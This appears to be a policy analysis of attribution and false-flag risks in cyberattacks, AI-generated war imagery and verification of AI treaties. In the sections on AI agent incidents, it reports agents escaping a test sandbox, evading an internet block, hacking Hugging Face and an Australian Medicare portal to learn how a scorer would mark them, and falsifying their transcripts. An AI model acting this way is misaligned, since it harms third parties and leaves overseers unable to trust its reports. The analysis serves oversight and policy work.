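Kaspersky's researchers also visited one of the victims in South Korea. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the motive and the attackers' methods did not fit Lazarus, so the researchers rechecked the match by hand. The matching feature, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, did not correspond to the program that contained it. Kaspersky concluded on its research site, Securelist, that somebody had deliberately copied the record from a North Korean sample. The researchers found further support in another version of the program, which someone had uploaded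 from France to a malware-scanning service on the day of the opening ceremony.

Kaspersky announced the forgery on 8 March, about a month after the attack. The finding is fairly credible because a Russian company had no obvious reason to clear North Korea when Russia was another suspect. But it did not show who had planted the record. American officials had told the Washington Post anonymously in February that they blamed Russian military intelligence. Another researcher, Michael Matonis, later examined the infrastructure instead of the code and found a link to the 2016 intrusions into American election systems. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic attack and several others.

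Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", according to The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018). This was too gloomy, since his own team had just exposed a forgery, but he was right to worry about mistakes. A government that wanted to punish North Korea could have cited the match in good faith during that month, and a guilty government can now dismiss any genuine match as planted.

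### A satellite picture of the wrong base

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, published two satellite pictures on X. The caption said they showed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar before and after it was completely destroyed. An AFP report in Dawn says researchers identified the "after" picture as an AI-altered version of a Google Earth image from the year before, which showed an American base in Bahrain. A row of parked cars stood in exactly the same positions in the "after" picture and the Google Earth image.

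AFP did not say how long the researchers took, but its report was out by mid-March, roughly two weeks after the war began, so they needed at most about two weeks and possibly only hours. By then the picture had millions of views. The researchers showed that the picture was fake, but this could not establish whether Iran had damaged the radar in Qatar, because a newspaper can illustrate a real strike with a fake photograph.

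Outsiders would have needed a recent picture of the right base to settle that, and commercial satellite companies were making such pictures harder to get. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs extended its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks. Vantor, another large provider, blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders.

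Such delays have an obvious military reason, since fresh images would help Iran see where its missiles had landed. But two weeks is far too long for anyone checking an alleged breach of a truce. In July 2026, four days after the attacks on three ships, Trump declared that the ceasefire with Iran was over. Governments with their own satellites would still have had current images, but neutral states and journalists would have had to take those governments' word for what they showed.

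New imagery of a site can show that a picture is fake without any argument over blurred details or odd shadows. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures of the civilian terminal on fire appeared online. Vantor compared them with its own new imagery and found that they were fake.

Pictures can be forged without AI. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that some of the false pictures were ordinary satellite images with damage added by hand. Fake pictures can also reach newsrooms through trusted suppliers. Der Spiegel removed several photographs that were very likely AI-generated from its coverage of Iran. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German picture databases through a French agency, so several newsrooms relied on suppliers that had not established where the pictures came from.

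### The graves in Minab

People also mistook a real photograph for a fake in this war. On 28 February, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, the foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated, and that later checks confirmed it was authentic.

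People had reasons to distrust the picture. The Iranian government had spent years dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and AI-generated pictures of the war were widespread. But distrust of the person who posts a photograph is weak evidence that the photograph is fake, and in this case it led people to deny real deaths.

Convincing fakes help anyone with something to hide, because they make real evidence easier to dismiss. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Fake pictures can increase it even when they support a true story. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the government's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but fact-checkers exposed the picture as fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the picture helped the Iranian government cast doubt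 on all the genuine evidence.

Someone can also plant a fake so that it will be exposed. In April 2024 an unknown person used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from a Gaza hospital. Others then circulated the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fabricated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original. In a treaty dispute, a government accused of a real violation could benefit in the same way if an obvious fake appeared among its accuser's evidence.

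Relying on visual clues alone can lead people to accept fakes or reject real images. Meaningless coordinates helped Hagin recognise a false satellite picture from Iran. But people online wrongly decided that Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money for his family, was an AI creation because the lettering on his blanket was garbled. The lettering was a misprint of the kind common on cheap textiles. Even accurate forensic work may not settle whether a video is being used as propaganda. The forensics expert Hany Farid found no sign of AI in a video of people cheering at a food distribution site in Gaza, but Alimardani and Rigot consider the way its publishers presented it to be propaganda.

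### What watermarks and signatures can prove

Google's image generators put an invisible watermark called SynthID, which software can detect, into the pictures they make. AFP found one in a false picture of an American or Israeli strike on a painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. A detected watermark is good evidence that a Google AI tool made or edited the image. It doesn't show which part is false, or that any part is, since a photographer may have used the tool only to sharpen a real picture.

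A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Many generators do not add watermarks, cropping or heavy editing can damage them, and images altered by hand never had them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a set of suspicious pictures are AI-generated, and that software can detect a watermark in 40 percent of those. If a picture has no detectable watermark, the chance that it is AI-generated falls only from 50 to about 38 percent. The drop would be large only if most AI-generated images had detectable watermarks.

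Signed provenance records help people prove that an image is genuine. When someone takes a photograph, the camera can record the time and place and calculate a short code from the file, called a hash, which changes if even one pixel is altered. The camera then signs the hash and the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change.

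A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. Signatures would have helped in Donbas in 2022, where investigators relied on unsigned file dates that anyone could have edited. But a signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged attack or of a picture on a screen. Its clock may be wrong, and someone may have stolen the key. If the accuser owns the camera, the signature shows only that the accuser vouches for the file. Even if Russia had signed the data from the drone controller it handed over in January 2026, outsiders would still have had to trust Russia about where the controller came from.

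A missing provenance record is poor evidence that an image was forged. Alimardani and Rigot complain that platforms strip these records when people upload pictures. Witnesses may also remove them to protect themselves. In Iran, guards searched phones at checkpoints and detained people who had footage of the protests. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses control which identifying details stay with a file. Official monitors don't need to hide from the police, so signing every image is easier for them and has few drawbacks.

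### Three incidents with AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction. Investigators of a cyberattack now have to ask whether a person or an agent carried it out and, if it was an agent, whether anyone instructed it to do so. Nobody has shown that any of the three incidents below was staged.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September and said it was highly confident about who was responsible. Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see the instructions the users had given Claude. But it did not publish the evidence for the link to China, so outsiders had to trust the company or a government that had seen more.

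The second incident was an accident, although the victim could not know this at first. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called those responsible "the attacker" and said the company did not know which AI model they had used. The company thought it could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

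The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI to discover unexpected behaviour in one of its tests, but nobody yet connected the two events.

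The link between OpenAI and the break-in emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. On its own, the server name could have meant that OpenAI was responsible, that it was another victim, or that somebody wanted to frame it, much as the attackers in 2018 had framed Lazarus. The case became strong because the two companies had collected their evidence separately and it matched. OpenAI announced the result on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

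OpenAI could have found out sooner. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents misusing a server during the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to that server. They took it offline, but testing resumed two days later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had missed several such warnings, and OpenAI acknowledged that some could have triggered an earlier response.

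In the third incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some internal files. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

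Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in parliament, which place the break-in early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in America). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company e-mailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the e-mail arrived.

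Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's own systems had not noticed the break-in. Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

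| Incident | When it happened | When someone identified the source | Who had the deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Winter Olympics | February 2018 | Forgery exposed in March 2018, Russian officers charged in October 2020 | Kaspersky for the forgery, American investigators for the charges |
| Espionage with Claude | Noticed in September 2025 | Made public in November 2025 | Anthropic |
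| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face together |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August inside OpenAI, 10 September for the government | OpenAI |

### An accident that looks like an attack, and the reverse

If Australian officials had detected the break-in in June, they would have seen an unknown intruder reading files on a government health system. They could reasonably have suspected foreign spies. Tracing the connection to an American company might not have ruled that out, since hackers often work through other people's computers. OpenAI could not have warned them at the time, because it did not learn of the break-in for almost eight weeks.

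Such a misunderstanding would probably do little harm between allies, but between rivals it could be an honest false alarm of the kind that ends a strict truce, or a pretext for a government that wanted to leave one. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might help clear up such a misunderstanding, but only after the developer has noticed what its system did.

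Conversely, a government that had ordered a cyberattack could say afterwards that an AI agent had escaped from a test. That excuse has been much more believable since the summer of 2026. It raises the same problem as Iran's reported claim in July that an "errant" faction had attacked the ships, but if nobody accepted the AI excuse, a company's mistake could start a conflict.

Some evidence can help distinguish an accident from a deliberate operation. An accident should follow earlier incidents of the same kind, and OpenAI's report describes some. On 8 May an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet tried to get around its internet block and failed, and by 26 May other agents had succeeded. An accident may also harm the agents' owner, and these agents attacked OpenAI's own systems as well. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,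 found that the agents were mainly trying to work out how an automated scorer would mark their test, an apparent purpose that would be odd for a spy.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No human team could easily invent that much material, but an AI model could produce it quickly, so the quantity is less convincing than it looks. Hugging Face's own record of more than 17,000 events is better evidence because OpenAI had no control over it, but it covers only what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems. The instructions that would show whether a person had told them to attack Hugging Face were on OpenAI's computers.

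### When the developer holds the evidence

OpenAI's admission is believable because it was embarrassing and Hugging Face's records supported it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company's account of why an incident happened, or how far it went, deserves more caution because the company has an interest in making the incident look unusual and contained.

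OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of these joined the attack.

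But OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out the limited period. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's handling of the affair. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, some of which presumably ran on OpenAI's models.

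METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, which are easier to trust because it was open about these limits. But a foreign government that suspected a deliberate attack would be unlikely to accept an inquiry on these terms.

The records were not entirely reliable. The agents had tried to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data. So a developer that hands over all its records in good faith can still provide some false evidence. Keeping copies of the logs where agents cannot reach them would help, as would comparing the logs with the victims' records.

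METR has since asked for wider access in future cases, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also suggests that a narrower first investigation could publish basic facts sooner. A narrower investigation would suit a truce better, because other governments would first need to know whose system carried out the attack and whether anyone had ordered it.

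Victims also need their own tools for analysing evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. A government investigating a rival's AI company could hardly depend on that company's models to analyse the evidence.

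A company may still decide whether anyone outside learns of an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October 2026 that notifying victims was at their discretion, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. On 10 November Albanese said Australia would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator that could impose penalties, in legislation planned for 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In the Medicare case, such a law could have removed most of the four-week delay between OpenAI's discovery and its e-mail, but it would not have shortened the preceding eight weeks, when neither the company nor the government knew about the incident.

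## AI agreements: what could be staged and what monitoring could show

The United States and China have no binding agreement that limits AI development, so neither has an AI treaty to leave yet. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A few hours before the dialogue and channel were announced, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. The announcement set no limits on AI development.

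The channel made some progress in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). That would help a government that wants to disclose an accident, but it would be less useful to one that has been hacked and wants to know who did it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how either government could assure the other that AI agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack.

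Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi said AI should always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is one official's account of a conversation, and the agreement he described has no inspectors and no definition of a major action. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told journalists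 that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Even a good channel works only while both governments keep it open. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they rarely used it.

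### Company promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have made safety commitments that loosen if a competitor moves ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

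The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks really have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

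Such clauses are sensible because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the condition for loosening the promise is a claim about another company. Outsiders can see a public release, which is what OpenAI's clause refers to, but they can't see how far a rival has got in private, and the rival may exaggerate its progress to attract investors. A company that wanted to drop a safeguard would therefore have little need to fake anything, because it could just believe a rumour. Nobody has shown that either company has used its clause in this way.

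### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would set binding limits on AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

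Nobody can measure that danger in advance, so the draft limits the computation used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because better methods would let a country do more within the same limit.

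Most of the monitoring tracks AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Within 120 days each country submits a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and updates it at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips requires two weeks' notice. Whistleblowers get protection from retaliation, a confidential reporting channel and offers of asylum.

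If a country suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and each country can receive up to 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. If either were the suspect, it would have to agree to its own inspection. An accuser on the Council could also veto an inspection that might clear its rival.

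The withdrawal clause uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's wording about "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it does not require the departing country to say what the events were. During the notice period, the country must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other countries may still attack its AI facilities if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

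A government that wants to race ahead would gain almost nothing by leaving lawfully on these terms. Heavy losses from leaving make the treaty hard to abandon, but they also make a good excuse more valuable, as in the model of staging. Accusing the rival of a material breach would be far more useful than giving notice, because the general law of treaties could let a country injured by such a breach suspend its own obligations while it still had its chips.

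The draft also gives accusations a more dangerous use. If there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any party may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Unauthorised training that breaks the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove what the training was for.

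Scher and colleagues' draft forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military objectives. The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but the statement does not have to include the evidence. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and if the United States or China was the attacker, it could presumably block a finding against itself.

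### Four possible accusations

A government looking for an excuse to leave a treaty like this could accuse its rival of conducting a secret training run, sabotaging a data centre or attacking with AI agents. It could also claim that an emergency requires it to leave. The table shows what each kind of monitoring could contribute. "Signed hardware records" are logs that a tamper-resistant processor attached to a chip would sign with a secret key.

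| Evidence | Secret training run | Sabotaged data centre | Attack by a rival's agents | Claimed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Show whether declared chips are missing, but can't rule out undeclared ones | Show whether the wreckage matches the register | Little, because agents can run on rented chips anywhere | Show whether a declared cluster is big enough for the claim |
| Signed hardware records | Show what declared chips computed | Show when faults began and in what order | Identify the machine, if it keeps such records | Confirm or refute a run on declared chips |
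| Network and power monitoring | Shows that chips were busy, seldom what they computed | Shows whether power failed before or after an intrusion | Traces the attack to a server, not to a person | Shows unusual activity at known sites |
| Inspections | Show whether a named site holds chips | Find physical tampering or an ordinary fault | Recover instructions and logs from the developer | Test the model, if the host allows it |
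| Whistleblowers | Reveal a hidden site | Reveal who caused the damage | Reveal whether anyone ordered the attack | Reveal that officials doubt their own claim |

A secret training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations could be small. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 325 chips could reach the limit in three months. They would cost around $10 million and use about as much electricity as a few hundred American homes. Satellites would probably miss a real site of this size, so an accuser who invented one would lose little credibility when satellites found nothing.

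The owner of a declared data centre has a better chance of being cleared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the owner keeps a record of everything the chips do. Inspectors re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and the owner then shows that the remaining chip time is too short for a banned run. For example, 1,000 H100s working for 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would have to account for just over two thirds of the chip time to rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations. If they assumed that the chips could run at full speed, they would have to account for 87 percent.

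Even then, several data centres might have shared a training run, each doing too little of the computing to look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but could not efficiently train a model together with other groups. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reliably show what chips are doing when a determined government is trying to hide it.

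None of this helps against a claim about undeclared chips. A government can open one building and show that it holds no chips, but the accuser can then name another. The accuser would find it most convenient to name a military or intelligence site, which the accused has an honest reason to keep closed. The draft treaty allows monitoring at such sites to be less intrusive, which makes the treaty easier to accept but makes it harder to disprove an accusation about them.

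### Sabotage or an ordinary fault?

Breakdowns are common in large data centres. Meta reported that its training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. It attributed most of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A government that wanted to accuse a rival of sabotage would have many real failures it could cite.

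Hardware records could expose some false accounts. If the cooling failed at 2 a.m. and the first suspicious login came at 4 a.m., the login did not cause the failure. But the alleged victim owns the building and most of the records, much as Russia controlled the drone debris in December 2025. Copies kept outside the country would be more credible. Physical inspection might show whether a pump wore out or was tampered with, but not always who did it.

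A government could also stage an attack to hide chips. It might claim that an explosion had destroyed thousands of them, then move them to a secret site. The draft treaty guards against this by counting broken chips as working until the coalition's technical body has certified their destruction, so inspectors would have to see the wreckage.

Some sabotage would be legal under the draft. The attacker has to publish its statement at the start or "as soon as security permits". Until it does, a government whose data centre had failed might not know whether the cause was a fault, a crime or an unannounced Protective Action.

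### Attacks by agents and claimed emergencies

AI agents can attack without their developer's knowledge, as they did at Hugging Face, and tracing them may depend on the developer's cooperation. Investigators who identified the model would often learn little about who was using it, because anyone can download an open model and run it on rented computers. A third party could use a Chinese model to attack an American target, or an American model to attack a Chinese one. A treaty that limits training would also have little direct bearing on such an attack, because the agents might come from a model that the treaty allows. The attack would then be a political reason to leave the treaty rather than a breach of the training limits.

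The hardest claim to check is a sudden emergency. A government might say that it could no longer wait because a rival had discovered how to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. Chip inventories can't refute this, because the claim is that large numbers of chips are no longer needed. Scher and colleagues warn that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach without foreign intelligence noticing. They estimate that better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year.

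*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them. For rules about what data centres compute, its answer is "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. For detecting and responding to computational emergencies, it is "No" today and "Maybe" after the same effort. An accusation about such an emergency would therefore be among the hardest to check, and it would also justify the fastest exit from an agreement.

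Outsiders could still ask how the accuser wants to respond to the emergency. If a new method has made training more dangerous, the obvious response is to tighten the limits, and the draft lets the head of its technical body tighten them immediately for thirty days. A government that instead leaves and trains bigger models may honestly fear that its rival will build them first, and Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could face that choice. But the government should still be able to explain why tighter limits and an inspection would not be enough.

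### Hidden violations and forged ones

The main verification reports focus on catching a government that hides a violation. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as tools that give one party more confidence in another's compliance, "typically by detecting violations". The adversary they consider is a well-funded state trying to evade the system. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover that tries to show it is following the rules and a Verifier that judges the evidence. They make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that methods will improve quickly and that countries can spread training over many small data centres, but none of the four concerns a Verifier that lies.

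This emphasis is reasonable, because a treaty is of little use if cheating goes undetected. But a system that is good at detecting hidden violations may not be good at showing that an alleged violation was invented. Aaron Scher helped write both reports and the draft treaty, so the three are not independent views of the problem.

Some of the proposed tools could be used to frame someone. Scher and Thiergart note that a person who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. They are worried about owners hiding chips, but an accuser with the same key could make a chip appear to be somewhere it should not be. A false whistleblower could describe a secret site, as an Iraqi defector once described mobile germ laboratories. A paying customer secretly working for the accuser could run banned work on a rival's computers, so that inspectors found a real violation the rival had never approved.

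Inspectors could expose all of these by comparing chips' signed locations with a physical count, asking a whistleblower for details that only an insider would know, and tracing who paid for the computing time. They could also examine disputed files in a data centre that both governments had checked in advance. Harack and colleagues propose such a data centre for confidential verification work.

No one has tested how often these checks would work against a capable forger. An exercise could help to find out. One team would hide a banned run in a mock data centre, another would try to frame an innocent data centre, and inspectors would not know which kind of case they had. The organisers should count false convictions as well as missed violations. Inspectors who catch 95 percent of hidden runs but also fall for half of the forgeries would be dangerous under a treaty that allows air strikes.

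### A thousand clusters and one violator

An accuser may not need to forge anything, because even an accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 clusters, one of which is breaking the rules. Their system detects 99 percent of violations and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of compliant clusters. On average, it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so an alarm has only a 9 percent chance of being right.

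If the inspectors check every cluster once a month, they will get about 120 false alarms a year. With half the clusters in each country, that is 60 each, three times the 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft treaty allows. Inspectors could resolve many alarms without a challenge inspection, by looking at records or asking for an explanation. But if 40 alarms were still open at the end of the year, a government that wanted to leave could pick the most suspicious one and present it in technical detail, perhaps without saying anything false.

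A second test would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave on average about 0.98 true alarms and 0.1 false ones, so a cluster flagged by both tests would have a 91 percent chance of being in violation. Governments should treat a single alarm as a reason to run another kind of check, and neutral states should ask how many similar alarms the accuser has not disclosed.

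The starting assumption matters as much as the test. An analyst who believes that 100 of the 1,000 clusters are breaking the rules would expect the same system to give 99 true alarms and 9 false ones. That analyst would consider a single alarm 92 percent likely to be right. Two honest experts with different starting assumptions could therefore disagree sharply about what the same alarm means.

### Would better verification help?

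Verification researchers are fairly optimistic. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work could make rules for data centres verifiable at scale while protecting each country's secrets. Scher and Thiergart also think many agreements are feasible, but say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. Until then, inspectors would have to make up for missing technology with physical access, which governments are least willing to grant.

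Daley argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. For example, monitoring might reveal that one country is much further ahead than either had thought. The leader would then have less reason to accept equal limits, and the other country might refuse terms that lock in its disadvantage. Secrecy sometimes makes a deal possible because it lets both sides think they got good terms.

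Inspections can also make a country less safe. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of known facilities, partly because these are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A country that distrusts its rivals would see a list of those facilities as a list of targets. Hardware that reveals only whether a rule has been broken would make inspections less dangerous and expose fewer secrets, but it can't hide where a large data centre is. Daley's point suggests that designers should consider what else a method reveals as well as how many violations it catches, but it doesn't mean that less monitoring is better.

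Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank with a hawkish view of nuclear deterrence, expect China to cheat. If they are right, an agreement with weak verification would restrain only the side that complied. Their view also deserves weight because a treaty has to withstand real cheating as well as false accusations. But expecting a country to cheat is not evidence that a particular data centre is breaking the agreement. A government that expects cheating will find almost any alarm convincing, as the last example shows. Chinese officials may likewise expect the United States to cheat, and Scher and colleagues assume that each country would suspect the other of hiding chips.

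Others would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each government would expect its rivals to disable any project it began in an aggressive bid for AI dominance, which in theory would deter it from trying. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, and later move to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

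A central dispute about this proposal is whether it matters that attribution is unclear. Supporters can argue that the saboteur does not need to be identified, because governments may stop funding dangerous projects if every one of them fails. Covert action may also let both sides avoid a public confrontation.

Critics reply that deterrence works badly if nobody knows what provoked an attack or who carried it out. A training run that fails because of a software bug may look like sabotage, so the owner may hit back at an innocent country. A third party could damage a data centre and let two rivals blame each other. If everyone expected such attacks, a government looking for an excuse could present any large failure as one.

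The critics seem to be right on this point. Sabotage may ruin a project even if nobody knows who did it, but the victim needs to know to avoid retaliating against the wrong country. Supporters could reduce this danger by agreeing on which projects must not be sabotaged and announcing serious sabotage afterwards, but they would then need many of the same inspections and rules as a treaty.

### Procedures that make pretexts harder

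The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but sets no deadline for the accuser to hand over its evidence. A better rule might require the accuser to produce its evidence within, say, three days or lose the right to act on the complaint. But this could force an honest accuser to choose between exposing a spy and dropping a true charge. A small panel of inspectors could examine the most secret evidence in private, though outsiders would then have to trust the panel.

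A joint inquiry should start automatically unless the parties vote to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has this rule on paper, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on that convention but reversed the default by requiring consensus. Automatic inquiries would stop a guilty government from blocking an inspection, and a dishonest accuser from avoiding one. They would also let hostile governments use inspections to collect secrets, so a yearly limit would still be necessary. If the violation is real, any notice gives the violator time to delete files. Watching the site and searching vehicles during the 24-hour wait, as the draft provides, would not prevent that.

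Graduated responses would match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. A single alarm might justify more monitoring, and a confirmed violation might justify taking some of the violator's chips. The draft already lists such steps, including sanctions, but lets governments skip the milder ones in emergencies. This is a large gap because the attacker initially decides what counts as an emergency. A treaty could require at least one independent confirmation before any attack, but when the danger is real and immediate, that requirement could be the treaty's worst flaw. Mild penalties also encourage cheating, as they did in the truce model, so the penalty for confirmed cheating has to outweigh the gain.

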